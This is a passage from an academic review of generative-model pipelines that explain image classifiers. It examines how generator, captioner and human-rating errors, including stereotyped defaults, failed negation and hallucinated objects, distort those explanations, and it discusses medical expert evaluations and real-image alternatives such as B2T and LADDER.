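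*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) uses the term *attribute hallucination* for properties a generator adds that the prompt doesn't imply. Its examples include a wedding cake that always comes out tall, tiered and white.

Such additions can be the same in every image. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, used five generators to produce 8,000 images of eight everyday objects from prompts such as "laptop for women". In 26.6% of the combinations of object, generator and demographic group, all 20 images had the same value for an attribute. Laptops for women, for instance, were rose gold.

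Uniformity is harder to correct than a skew. If a generator draws 80 men and 20 women, a pipeline can still compare their acceptance rates. But if every laptop for women is rose gold, there is no other colour to compare, and fifty more images from the same prompt probably won't supply one. Somebody has to notice the colour before the pipeline can name a different one in the prompt.

An explicit request doesn't always work either. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes: one neutral, one that asks for a stereotypical attribute, and one that asks for its opposite. Given the neutral prompts, Qwen-Image, an openly available generator, showed the stereotype in 52% of images and the opposite in 5%. Dai and colleagues had picked these scenes from 4,705 candidates for showing such a default, so the 52% is not a general rate. About a third of all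 the candidates leaned towards the stereotype.

Their more useful result concerns the scenes in which all three neutral images showed the stereotype. In those scenes, requests for the stereotype succeeded in 97% of images. When the opposite was requested, 54% of images showed it and 31% showed the stereotype instead.

These rates would distort a comparison between the two requests. A classifier that accepts only the stereotypical attribute would accept 97% of one set and 31% of the other, a difference of 66 points instead of 100. For a classifier that accepts only the opposite attribute, the difference would be 51 to 54 points. The pipeline would therefore measure a weaker bias in the second classifier, although both are equally biased. This may be part of the reason SAIA did worse on reversed demographic pairings. Dai and colleagues didn't test FLUX.1-dev, which Li and colleagues used to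 generate SAIA's test images, but Stable Diffusion 3 behaved much like Qwen-Image.

*Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) attributes such failures to correlations in the training data, meaning that the generator has learned spurious features of its own.

### Rare concepts, counts and positions

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao and colleagues compared 34 models, including text-to-image generators, and found that performance on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training examples containing it. Going from 10,000 examples to 100,000 therefore brings about the same gain as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so models improve slowly on rare concepts as training sets grow. Outsiders can't easily count the examples used for the newest commercial generators, because the developers keep the training data private.

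*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal and colleagues, 2024) explains how a generator can produce something that no training image contained. A diffusion model learns a smooth function, so it can blend two separate groups of training images into a picture that belongs to neither. In experiments with simple shapes, the models drew combinations that never appeared in training. A classifier's response to such a picture may not tell us anything about how it responds to photographs.

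Image generators still often produce surplus objects. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven generator set-ups, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2-dev, on a total of 211,200 images. Each prompt contained one to four statements about objects, such as "a red cup" or "the backpack is above the parking meter". A program built from object detectors checked every statement. On 600 images, its results matched the majority judgement of three human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Of the statements that failed, 15.0% did so because the image contained too many copies of an object.

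Accuracy fell steeply as the prompts grew longer. The best generator got 76.3% of images right when the prompt made one positive statement, but no generator exceeded 17.9% with three statements or 8.4% with four. Stable Diffusion 1.5 got only 7.3% right with two positive statements. DEXTER's prompts contain up to six chosen words, so many of its images probably lack something that the prompt names. Captioning the images partly protects DEXTER, because its report is then based on the captions rather than the prompt. LINE returns the concept from the prompt without any check that the images show it.

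Image generators have improved most at positioning objects and drawing the right number of them. *GenEval*, an older benchmark, tests both with short prompts. *Nucleus-Image* (2026), written by the developers of a new generator, reports that on GenEval FLUX.1-dev placed objects correctly in 22% of cases, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large in 34% and Qwen-Image in 76%. Qwen-Image also drew the right number of objects in 89% of cases. *EPIC* (2026) warns that GenEval's automatic checker can fail to recognise objects in pictures from recent generators, but that error would understate the improvement. Harder tests still find weaknesses. *SANEval* (2026), which tested six generators on about 5,250 prompts, found several, including errors in counting and in matching properties to objects.

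The 22% matters for SAIA because it uses FLUX.1-dev. If a classifier responds to an object's position, and the failed pictures place the object at random, a test with this generator would show roughly a fifth of the true effect.

### The word "not"

To test a concept, a pipeline needs pictures with and without it. Prompts that say what to leave out often fail. Elfatairy and colleagues found that, averaged over their generators, requests for a colour, such as "a red cup", succeeded in 85.0% of images, while requests to avoid one, such as "a non-red cup", succeeded in 31.3%. Across the whole benchmark, 280,067 statements failed, 41.5% of them because the picture showed what the prompt ruled out.

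Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, compared pairs of prompts such as "a desk with a lamp" and "a desk without a lamp". Their 916,272 images came from six generators. For each pair, three vision models rated how clearly the concept appeared, and the sensitivity score is

$$\text{NSI} = R^{+} - R^{-}$$

where $R^{+}$ is the rating for the positive prompt and $R^{-}$ the rating for the negated one. A perfect generator with perfect raters would score 1. The three openly available generators scored at most 0.038, and GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image reached about 0.09.

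These scores make the generators look worse at negation than they are, because a low score can mean either that the lamp appeared both times or that it was hardly visible either time. Depending on the generator, the concept appeared clearly under both prompts in 8% to 19% of pairs, and the negation only partly suppressed it in another 9% to 25%. In most of the rest, the concept was too faint for the raters to decide, even under the positive prompt. Almost no pairs showed the concept only under the negated prompt.

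Suppose a vase detector gives a score of 0.80 to a vase with flowers and 0.08 to one without. If 15% of the pictures generated for "a vase without flowers" contain flowers anyway, the measured difference shrinks from 0.72 to 0.61, which is tolerable. For colours, where about two thirds of the negated prompts fail, the difference could shrink to less than a third of its true size. A better prompt names what should appear instead, such as "a silver cup", but this introduces a new property that might itself affect the classifier.

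### Captions of things that are not there

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that captioners are especially likely to invent objects that often accompany the ones in the picture. For example, if a picture shows harnessed dogs in snow but no sled, a captioner may add the sled to its description, which hides the evidence that the classifier relies on a spurious feature.

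Recent audits more often measure wrong answers to set questions than invented details in free captions, so they give only a rough idea of how often captioners invent details. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o label the properties of their generated objects, and a person who checked 1,040 labels rejected 80 (7.7%). Most of the rejected labels were borderline cases, so the rate of invention was probably lower than that. A free caption leaves more room for invention than a question with fixed options, such as a car's body type.

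Elfatairy and colleagues tested eight vision-language models as judges of whether an image satisfied its prompt. Human annotators rejected 16% to 32% of the images that a judge had accepted, depending on the model. Each image required an average of 4.66 answers, so the error rate per question was lower. The best judge agreed with the majority of annotators slightly better than individual annotators agreed with one another.

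All eight judges also agreed less with people when the question was "is the bench non-wooden?" than when it was "is the bench wooden?". A pipeline that checks whether an editor removed a pair of glasses should therefore use the question "is the person wearing glasses?" and count "no" as a success.

The choice of vision-language model can also change the result considerably. The default of 52% for Qwen-Image comes from Qwen3-VL. GPT-5.4 found the stereotype in 37.0% of the same images and chose "neither" for 60%. The two models gave opposite answers for only 0.8% of images, so they differed mainly in how much evidence each required before choosing an answer other than "neither".

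Random errors make a real association look weaker. In the earlier example of GIFT's correlation filter, the score was 28%. If the vision-language model that checks for the concept is wrong 7.7% of the time, whether or not the concept is present, the score falls to about 19%.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can create a false association. If DEXTER's captioner keeps mentioning sleds that aren't in the pictures of dogs in snow, generating more captions will repeat the error. An object detector that searches the images for sleds might catch it. None of these recent tests included GPT-4o mini or Pixtral-12B, the captioners in DEXTER and in GIFT's tests on faces and street scenes, so how often they invent details remains unknown.

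### Four ways a concept escapes

An image generator learns to link words to pictures from captions. If captions rarely mention a property, the generator may not learn a usable link between that property and a word, even if the property appears in millions of training photographs. A concept can go unidentified in four ways, each with a different remedy.

Sometimes there is no word for the property a classifier uses, as with the pale area at the bottom of the frame that the wolf classifier used, or a subtle mixture of texture and colour. Methods that start by changing the image, such as StylEx and DiG-IN, can still make the property visible, but a person has to recognise it.

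In other cases the word exists, but the generator hasn't learned to draw what it describes. "Howler monkey" may be an example for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Comparing the generated pictures with a few photographs would reveal the problem, and further training on such photographs might fix it. An automatic check is less reliable, because the checking model may fail on the same concepts as the generator. Udandarao and colleagues found that models that recognise images depend on training examples in the same way as models that generate them.

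A generator may also draw a concept only alongside things that usually appear with it. If it always draws huskies in snow, the pictures will pass a check for huskies, but the classifier's score will reflect the husky and the snow together. The remedy is to check the pictures for snow as well, and to edit it out or paste the husky onto another background.

Finally, text may not be precise enough to specify the feature, such as a fine texture or the exact angle of an edge. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, where they used nearly the same steps as the pipelines for classifiers to describe what activates individual neurons in two visual areas of the monkey brain. Instead of live neurons, they used *digital twins*, networks trained to predict a neuron's response to any image. The twins covered 438 neurons from V1, where many cells respond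 to edges at a particular angle, and 205 from V4, a later area whose cells respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture.

For each neuron, the researchers found the 15 ImageNet photographs with the highest predicted responses. Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned the photographs, condensed the captions into a description and wrote 15 new prompts from it. Imagen 4.0 generated the test images from these prompts. But the generator had "no mechanism" for drawing an edge at the angle a neuron preferred, so the researchers rotated every image through 360 degrees, shifted and resized it slightly, and kept the version with the highest predicted response.

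After this search, 96.1% of the V1 neurons responded more strongly to their best generated image than to 95% of ImageNet photographs. Random photographs that went through the same search reached that level for only 8.1% of the neurons, so the descriptions clearly helped. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked less well in V1, where they succeeded for 56.6% of the neurons tested, compared with 97.6% in V4. Lad and colleagues can't tell whether the limit lies in language itself, in the vision-language model or in the image generator. They also point out that all the models in their pipeline learned from similar images, which may make the models' agreement look better than it is.

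Some units in a classifier respond to edges, especially in the early layers. If a unit responds only to edges within 15 degrees of its preferred angle, and a generator draws edges at random angles, only about one picture in six will activate the unit, because edge angles repeat every 180 degrees. A correct description of the unit will then receive a low score. Rotating the pictures would fix this. Ordinary image processing can also set size, position, brightness and blur without a prompt, but it can't control fine texture as easily.

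### When a pipeline finds no effect

Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation". When Dai and colleagues asked for "a woman mover", it still drew a man in every image they sampled. This is a real example of the case $q = 0$, where the generator never renders the concept. A classifier that accepts movers only if they are women would reject all the pictures from both prompts, so the pipeline would measure no effect of gender, even though the classifier depends only on gender.

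To interpret equal scores, a pipeline has to check both sets of pictures for the concept. Gautam and colleagues sort their pairs of prompts in a similar way.

| Prompt includes the concept | Prompt excludes the concept | What equal scores mean |
|---|---|---|
| Concept appears | Concept is absent | The classifier probably doesn't depend on the concept in these scenes |
| Concept appears | Concept appears anyway | The test never removed the concept |
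| Concept is absent | Concept is absent | The test never showed the concept |

Only the top row is evidence about the classifier. DEPICT's concept classifier provides this kind of check, but DiffEx's ranking and LINE's scoreboard record only how the network under study responds. A low rank on either list could therefore fall under any of the three rows.

### Older and newer generators

Newer generators would solve some of these problems. The table compares them with the generators that the pipelines used, or close relatives of those. The figures on statements come from Elfatairy and colleagues, those on positions from *Nucleus-Image*, and those on occupations from Gupta and Brown.

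| Test | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|
| One positive statement correct | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 36.1% | FLUX.2-dev: 76.3% |
| Two positive statements correct | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 7.3% | FLUX.2-dev: 50.1% |
| One negated statement correct | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 44.1% | FLUX.2-dev: 42.6% |
| Two positive and two negated statements correct | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 0.5% | FLUX.2-dev: 6.4% |
| Objects in the right position | FLUX.1-dev: 22% | Qwen-Image: 76% |
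| Men in pictures of 20 occupations | SDXL: 81.0% | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium: 70.1% |

Newer generators are much better at drawing what the prompt requests, so when the concept is common, an effect of zero is less likely to mean that the generator failed to draw it. They are no better at leaving out one specified thing. A weak generator can satisfy the prompt "a non-red cup" by chance if it draws a cup in another colour, whereas a stronger one may respond more reliably to the word "red" and draw a red cup. Elfatairy and colleagues also tried Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a text encoder trained to handle negation, which raised its overall accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%.

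Image generators' default choices have not faded as much as their accuracy has improved. Dai and colleagues rated neutral images of their selected scenes for stereotyping on a scale from 0 to 5. Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 3.2 and matched the rest of the prompt in 78% of images, while GPT Image 2 averaged 3.5 and matched it in 99.6%. Newer generators' images are not always more varied, either. Choi and colleagues used a measure that is 0 when all values of a property are equally common and 1 when every picture has the same value. SDXL averaged 0.40 and Imagen 4 improved on that with 0.34, but FLUX.2 Pro (0.51), GPT Image-1 (0.55) and Qwen-Image (0.63) were more uniform.

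All these tests measured pictures generated from text. DiffEx and GIFT edit existing images, which already determine much of the scene, so the figures on neutral prompts apply less directly to them than to DEXTER, LINE or SAIA.

DEXTER and DiG-IN can't switch to just any image generator, because they need the gradient through it. This rules out commercial services that return only a finished picture. LINE and SAIA could use such a service, but it may not return an image. Google's Nano Banana 2 produced no image for 21.2% of Dai and colleagues' neutral requests. Most of the failed requests were for scenes about race, religion and professions, where a developer might most want to test a classifier for bias.

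## What lay raters, language models and medical experts can judge

Several research teams have asked people to judge finished explanations, because error rates for generators and captioners don't show whether anyone can understand the result. Some teams have also used a language model as a judge. Kazimi and colleagues rely mainly on user studies to evaluate DiffEx, arguing that explanations exist to help people and that the field has no accepted benchmark for evaluating them. The value of these judgments depends on what the raters saw and what the researchers asked them.

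### Naming an edit to a bird

In the first of their two studies, 50 people on Prolific, a website for paid research studies, compared original pictures of birds and faces with edited versions. Given the intended change, such as the colour of the beak, they rated how likely it was that the edited picture reflected it. They also rated whether the edit had left everything else alone. On scales from 1 to 5, the first rating averaged 3.4 for birds and 3.7 for faces, and the second averaged 3.2 for both.

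Kazimi and colleagues take this to mean that the edits kept unrelated changes to a minimum. But 3.2 is just above the middle of the scale, and we can't tell whether it is good without ratings of another editor. The ratings also count all side effects alike, even though a small change in the plumage might account for most of the change in the classifier's score, while a slightly different background may not affect it at all.

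In the second study, 35 people looked at edited pictures of birds and chose which of four attributes each picture highlighted. With Grad-CAM they saw a heat map over the picture, with StylEx the picture alone, and with DiffEx the picture with the attribute's name beside it. They chose correctly 53% of the time with Grad-CAM, 76.5% with StylEx and 88.4% with DiffEx, compared with 25% for guessing.

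Since the name was also one of the four options, a participant could answer correctly for DiffEx without looking at the bird. DiffEx produces such names automatically, which is convenient, but participants could have copied a wrong name just as easily. In the sample question for Grad-CAM, by contrast, the options included both the shape and the colour of the beak, and a heat map can't distinguish between them. For beak shape, 50% chose correctly, about what we would expect if everyone had recognised the beak and then guessed between its shape and colour.

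Neither study included questions about the classifier. The table compares how often participants recognised an attribute with the average change in the bird classifier's score when DiffEx edited that attribute.

| Attribute | Change in score | Recognised with DiffEx | Recognised with StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the upper parts | 0.55 | 88% | 65% |
| Colour of the head | 0.55 | 97% | 91% |
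| Crest | 0.13 | 88% | 68% |
| Texture of the feathers | 0.04 | 91% | 82% |

Participants recognised feather texture at least as often as the colour of the upper parts, although texture hardly affected the classifier and the colour of the upper parts was one of the two most influential attributes. An explanation that wrongly presented feather texture as decisive would still be easy to understand.

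### Comparing pictures with heat maps

Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for small paid tasks, to make a comparison that does involve the classifier. Each worker saw 15 pictures that DEXTER or DiffExplainer had generated for internal features of an ImageNet classifier, each beside a real photograph with a heat map for the same feature. The workers said whether the picture resembled the area that the heat map marked in red in shape, colour, texture, material, meaning or context, in several of these, or in none.

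The workers chose meaning and context more often for DEXTER, and shape, colour and texture more often for DiffExplainer. They also chose "none" less often for DEXTER. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but the standard test assumes independent answers, and each worker gave 15, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

The heat map limited what the workers could judge. If the red area covers a snowy slope, a picture of snow will seem to match it even if the feature responds only to brightness. A picture that matches the area in meaning also isn't necessarily a more faithful explanation than one that matches it in texture. If the feature responds to a texture, DiffExplainer's more abstract patterns might explain it better.

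### Ratings from people who knew the answer

The same workers then rated DEXTER's four reports on age classifiers, in which gender was only one of several possible biases. For the report on ages 20 to 29 from the skewed classifier, the workers read that an overrepresentation of men had introduced a gender bias, then judged whether the report accurately identified it. For the balanced classifier, they read that the researchers had removed the bias, then judged whether the report identified its absence.

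GPT-4 rated the reports too. Its instructions were similar, but they also described the two training sets. It answered 20 times per report and rated overall quality and consistency separately. All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Age group | Workers | GPT-4, overall | GPT-4, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many men | 20–29 | 4.20 | 4.29 | 4.58 |
| Balanced | 20–29 | 3.89 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
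| Too many women | 50–59 | 4.10 | 4.63 | 3.66 |
| Balanced | 50–59 | 3.88 | 4.19 | 3.68 |

A one-line report saying "This classifier has a gender bias because its training data contained too many men" would probably receive a high rating, even though anyone could write it from the question alone. Raters who know the answer can check whether a report contains it, but not whether the pipeline discovered it.

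The workers also had little time to look more closely. They spent an average of 10.3 minutes on 19 questions, or about 33 seconds per question, including the time to write a reason for each answer. They received 50 cents.

The instructions to GPT-4 define the consistency rating as agreement between the report and the question, although Carnemolla and colleagues describe it as a measure of agreement with the classifier's behaviour. GPT-4 could penalise a claim that contradicted the question, but without images, captions or classifier scores in the prompt, it could not recognise an invented claim that fitted the question. It might even mark down a true finding about skin tone because the question mentioned only gender.

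The DEXTER paper also reports that GPT-4's overall ratings are statistically equivalent to the workers', allowing a difference of up to 0.5 points. The two averages are 4.48 and 4.01, so their difference is only 0.03 points below this limit. That margin is no larger than the expected uncertainty in the workers' average alone, so the published averages give little support to the claim. The rankings differ too. The workers rated both reports on the skewed classifier above both reports on the balanced one, while GPT-4 gave its highest rating to a report on the balanced classifier, 0.91 points above the workers' rating. Asking GPT-4 twenty times doesn't correct a constant bias in its ratings.

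### What a rating depends on

A rater has an explanation $E$ and some knowledge $K$, and gives a rating $r(E, K)$. Faithfulness is a relation $F(E, f)$ between the explanation and the classifier $f$. Now replace $f$ with another classifier $f'$ that relies on something else, and show the rater the same explanation and the same background information. Then

$$r(E,K) \text{ stays the same, although } F(E,f) \neq F(E,f')$$

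Ratings can therefore reflect faithfulness only as far as $K$ includes evidence about the classifier. In the first DiffEx study, $K$ consisted of two pictures and the name of an attribute. In the rating of DEXTER's reports, $K$ included the composition of the training data, which makes a gender bias likely but doesn't prove that the classifier learned one. Beyond that, the raters could judge only how clear a report was and how well it matched their existing beliefs.

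Clarity matters because people can't use an explanation they don't understand, and a low rating can expose a real fault, such as an editor that redraws the whole bird. But a small change would have made the DEXTER study more informative. The researchers could have shown workers both reports for one age group and asked which classifier had learned from skewed data, a question that random guesses would get right half the time. Researchers could also ask readers to predict how the classifier will score new photographs, which is the human equivalent of the predictiveness score that Li and colleagues used for SAIA.

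### A clinical panel examines StylEx

Unlike most crowd workers, medical experts know what a disease looks like, so they can notice when a classifier appears to rely on something that makes no clinical sense. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx to classifiers for eight tasks involving retinal photographs, outer-eye photographs and chest X-rays. Doctors routinely do some of these tasks, such as spotting a cataract, but they don't normally judge a patient's haemoglobin level from a photograph of the eye.

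The researchers used only classifiers that performed well, with an AUROC of roughly 0.8 or more. They trained a StylEx generator for the images, then looked for coordinates that often shifted the classifier's prediction by more than 0.15. They discarded coordinates that raised the prediction for some images and lowered it for others, because these tended to produce unrealistic pictures. But this filter would also remove a real feature that has opposite effects in two groups of patients.

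A panel that included machine learning engineers, social scientists and a clinical specialist then examined the before-and-after pictures. The specialist, an ophthalmologist for the eye images and a cardiothoracic radiologist for the X-rays, suggested what had changed, and the whole panel discussed why the change might help the classifier.

Many of the changes were signs doctors already knew. For cataracts, StylEx added spokes to the lens and dimmed the red reflex, the reddish glow of the pupil in a flash photograph. For abnormal chest X-rays, it enlarged the left side of the heart. These results are good evidence that the method can find medically relevant features, because the classifier's prediction changed with each one.

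The panel also identified features that probably had nothing to do with the disease. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. The panel pointed out that low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, and the coordinate that controlled eyeliner thickness was also correlated with the classifier's prediction that the patient was female. In chest X-rays, a change in exposure raised the predicted probability of an abnormality. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, and the panel suggested that the classifier had learned to recognise images from those machines.

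Even experts sometimes found the changes hard to describe. The paper calls the exposure problem underexposure in its abstract and overexposure in its results. Lang and colleagues also found visible changes in the animations that the experts could neither describe clearly nor explain. Such a change might be a flaw in the generator or an undocumented sign of disease, and we can't tell which from its unfamiliarity alone.

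Some findings contradicted the panel's expectations. Older people tend to have higher blood sugar and a thicker corneal arcus, a pale ring around the edge of the cornea. Yet a thicker ring lowered the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar. The panel suggested that the screening programme that supplied the photographs had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were unusually healthy.

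That may well be right, and the patient records could confirm it. But if the ring had raised the prediction, age would have been an equally convincing explanation. When experts can explain an effect in either direction, their explanation is weak evidence that the generator has correctly shown what the classifier uses.

The choice of experts also affects the interpretation. One classifier predicted patients' race from chest X-rays, and more visible bones raised its predicted probability that a patient was Black. Some studies report racial differences in bone density, so a purely medical panel might have attributed this to biology. Lang and colleagues' panel noted that race is a social category and that differences in people's environments could be responsible.

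Lang and colleagues stress that their method doesn't establish causes and isn't meant to explain individual predictions in a clinic. The eyeliner finding needs a further test even as a claim about the classifier, because changing the coordinate might also darken the lashes or alter the skin around the eye. Painting eyeliner onto unaltered photographs would show whether eyeliner alone is enough to change the classifier's output.

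### Retinal images that pass for real

In *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023) asked specialists whether they could recognise generated images. The researchers trained a diffusion model on retinal photographs and used a classifier's gradient to steer it to add or remove signs of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes.

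Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers who work with eye images saw three pictures at a time, two real and one generated, for up to 20 seconds and had to pick the generated one. They were right in 36.3% of cases, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. With an older method that used no diffusion model, the ophthalmologists were right 90.4% of the time.

If people truly recognise a share $d$ of the generated pictures and guess at the rest, the share of correct answers is

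$$p = d + \frac{1-d}{3}$$

An accuracy of 36.3% therefore corresponds to recognising about 4% of the new pictures, and 90.4% to recognising about 86% of the old ones. The later journal version, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, accurately describes the same task as an assessment of realism, since a specialist can do it without knowing anything about the classifier.

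How the researchers achieved this realism makes the pictures harder to interpret. When the gradient came only from the ordinary classifier they wanted to explain, the lesions added to healthy retinas were hardly noticeable. Like DVCE, their method therefore uses a second, robust classifier, which is less accurate but has a gradient that produces clearly visible lesions. To keep the result close to the first classifier, they allowed the combined gradient to deviate from the first one by at most 30 degrees. If the original angle between the two gradients is between 30 and 120 degrees, the combined direction is

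$$\cos(30^\circ)\,\hat g + \sin(30^\circ)\,\hat u \approx 0.87\,\hat g + 0.50\,\hat u$$

Here $\hat g$ is the direction of the first classifier's gradient, and $\hat u$ is the direction of the part of the second classifier's gradient that is perpendicular to it. The first classifier, the one under study, provides most of the guidance, but the lesions become conspicuous only when the second is also used. The finished picture usually changes the first classifier's output, but an ophthalmologist can't tell by looking whether the lesions caused this or whether barely visible changes would have been enough.

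The number of lesions also depends on a setting, because a stronger penalty for departing from the original photograph gives fewer and smaller lesions. Even with the strongest of the three penalties the researchers compared, the model's edits changed the classifier's answer from healthy to diseased for about 96% of the photographs. The researchers chose a weaker penalty, partly because with the strongest one the model often failed to change the answer from diseased to healthy, which required removing lesions. They call the choice within the suitable range "frankly a qualitative judgment". A doctor who sees five large haemorrhages in such a picture therefore shouldn't conclude that the classifier needs that many to change its answer.

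### When an implausible image is the accurate one

The specialists were better at spotting generated OCT scans, which show a cross-section of the retina. When the model turned a diseased scan into a healthy one, the ophthalmologists identified the generated image in 66.7% of cases, which by the same formula means they recognised about half. The model had filled in cavities with normal-looking tissue but left the retina at an abnormal thickness. AI researchers recognised fewer of the generated scans. Ilanchezian and colleagues attribute this to the researchers' limited experience with the diseases, since a scan can look realistic overall while its signs of disease are wrong.

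The incorrect thickness has two possible causes. The diffusion model may have been unable to restore a normal retina, or the classifier may have relied on texture and ignored thickness, so that its gradient did not steer the diffusion model towards correcting it. Ilanchezian and colleagues consider the second explanation possible because most of their OCT scans show advanced disease, which a classifier might recognise from texture alone. If that explanation is correct, the implausible image reveals a weakness in the classifier, and a better diffusion model that corrected the thickness on its own would hide that weakness. The ophthalmologists can see that something is wrong with the scan, but they can't tell which model caused it.

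The reverse case, a plausible image that misrepresents how the classifier works, is harder to notice. He and Gori, for example, make counterfactuals without using a classifier. On brain scans with and without tumours, a separately trained classifier assigned the intended label to 91% of the results, and a radiologist might also find such an image realistic and medically sensible. But if the classifier recognised tumour patients by the brightness of the scan, a realistic tumour in the image would strengthen the mistaken belief that it looks for tumours.

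### Retinal edits from a general-purpose generator

DiffEx changes retinal photographs with Stable Diffusion XL, which wasn't built for medical images. The raters in its two user studies saw only birds and faces, and laypeople could hardly have judged whether an edit really shows glaucoma. Kazimi and colleagues ranked ten retinal concepts, including cataract, which changed the classifier's score by just 0.04. A cataract clouds the lens at the front of the eye, so it should appear as haze in a photograph of the retina. An ophthalmologist could tell from the edited pictures whether the generator had drawn haze, something else or nothing. Without that check, the low score might reflect the generator's failure to draw a cataract.

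*Medical domain knowledge in domain-agnostic generative AI* reports how a trainee pathologist, a radiologist and an internist rated pictures from GLIDE, an early general-purpose diffusion model, on a scale from 0 to 4. For each of 274 prompts, they saw four pictures and rated only the best style and the best content. For images of tissue under a microscope, the median was 3 for style but only 2 for content. A newer generator may well do better, but good style with poorer content is the combination most likely to mislead a layperson, because the picture looks like a medical image but contains the wrong findings. DiffEx starts from real photographs, which already have the right style, so its errors are more likely to be in the content.

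Such pictures are becoming easier to make. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, a blinded study with radiologists, notes that large multimodal models can generate medical images from plain-language prompts without special training. It also suggests that prompts based on real radiology reports may describe diseases more accurately than generic ones. Such prompts could make the images more realistic, but a real report often mentions several findings, which makes it harder to change only one, as with the full reports in DEPICT's captions.

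Medical experts would help more to explain a classifier if researchers asked them what had changed in an image instead of whether it looked real. An ophthalmologist could compare each original with its edited version, without seeing the instruction, and list every clinical difference. Suppose the instruction was to add a haemorrhage, and the lists for 100 edits mention a haemorrhage in 80 cases and new exudates in 30. The rendering rate $q$ is then 80%, and the rate at which the edits add exudates, which were not requested, is 30%. The researchers could then compare the classifier's scores for added haemorrhages with and without new exudates.

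## Comparison with explanations built from real images

Several methods explain image classifiers without generating pictures. They look for patterns in a classifier's mistakes, copy material from one image into another, or edit the numbers that represent an image. If a haemorrhage comes from a real photograph, an ophthalmologist doesn't have to check whether a generator drew it correctly.

### Keywords from misclassified photographs

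B2T (Bias-to-Text), which Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, starts with labelled photographs that the classifier gets wrong. A captioner describes the misclassified photographs in each class, and a program extracts the words that keep recurring. CLIP then scores each word $a$:

$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, \mathcal{D}_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, \mathcal{D}_{\text{correct}})$$

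Here sim is the average similarity between the word and a set of images. For misclassified waterbirds in the Waterbirds data, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "woods" 2.24, while "bird", which fits every picture in the class, scored −0.09. The high-scoring keywords describe what the photographs show instead of the water the classifier relies on. For a classifier of blond hair trained on CelebA, the keyword was "man", because most blond people in those photographs are women.

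Kim and colleagues also ran B2T on classifiers trained to be less biased. "Man" and "bamboo" disappeared from the keywords, and the score of "seagull" for misclassified landbirds fell from 3.10 to 1.85. The keywords therefore depend on the classifier and not just on the captioner. A second check is less convincing. Across the waterbird keywords, the score had a correlation of −0.95 with the classifier's accuracy on images that fit the keyword. But the same CLIP similarities determine both the score and which images count as fitting, so the two numbers would correlate strongly even if CLIP matched images to keywords incorrectly.

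Real photographs can reveal cues that nobody would have listed in advance. On household photographs from countries with different incomes, B2T found the keywords "cave" for wardrobes and "fire" for stoves that an ImageNet classifier had misclassified. It also found "flower" for ants that CLIP mistook for bees. This fits the flowers that DiffExplainer generated for "bee", although the classifiers were different. Other keywords exposed faulty labels. For example, "bee" appeared for photographs labelled as flies that had been counted as mistakes, because they actually showed bees.

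B2T depends on its captioner too. It found "man", "forest" and "beach" with all five captioners that Kim and colleagues tried, but it found "lake" with only one, and missed "boat" with that one. Kim and colleagues expect captioners to do worse on medical and satellite images. A captioner also describes the whole photograph, including parts that the classifier ignores. *ViG-Bias* (2024) addresses this by using visual explanations, such as heat maps, to direct the captioner towards the spurious features.

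### Translating the classifier's features into text

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, start from the classifier's internal features instead of captions of its mistakes:

1. A program fits a linear map $\pi$ that turns the classifier's features $\Phi(x)$ for an image into CLIP's features for the same image.
2. For each class, it subtracts the average translated features of the misclassified images from those of the correctly classified ones:
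$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(\Phi(x)) \mid \text{correct}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(\Phi(x)) \mid \text{wrong}\big]$$
3. It retrieves the captions, or sentences from radiology reports, that lie closest to $\Delta$.
4. GPT-4o reads these sentences without seeing any images, proposes attributes that the classifier may rely on, and writes test sentences for each.
5. The program uses the test sentences to find images without the attribute, and checks whether the classifier makes more errors on them.

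On chest X-rays, the classifier recognised a collapsed lung in about 98% of patients with a chest tube but only 31% of those without one. The tube is a treatment, so the classifier would miss many patients who have not yet been treated. The comparison doesn't prove that the tube causes the difference, because patients with tubes may also have larger collapses.

LADDER can also find faults that would be hard to describe in a prompt for an image generator. From the records that accompany mammograms, GPT-4o identified a gap of 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and other patients, and a gap of ten points between two file formats that differ in whether low pixel values appear black or white. In a test with artificial images, it found from the captions that a classifier relied on a yellow box being to the left of a red one, a relation that DEXTER's fixed sentence cannot express.

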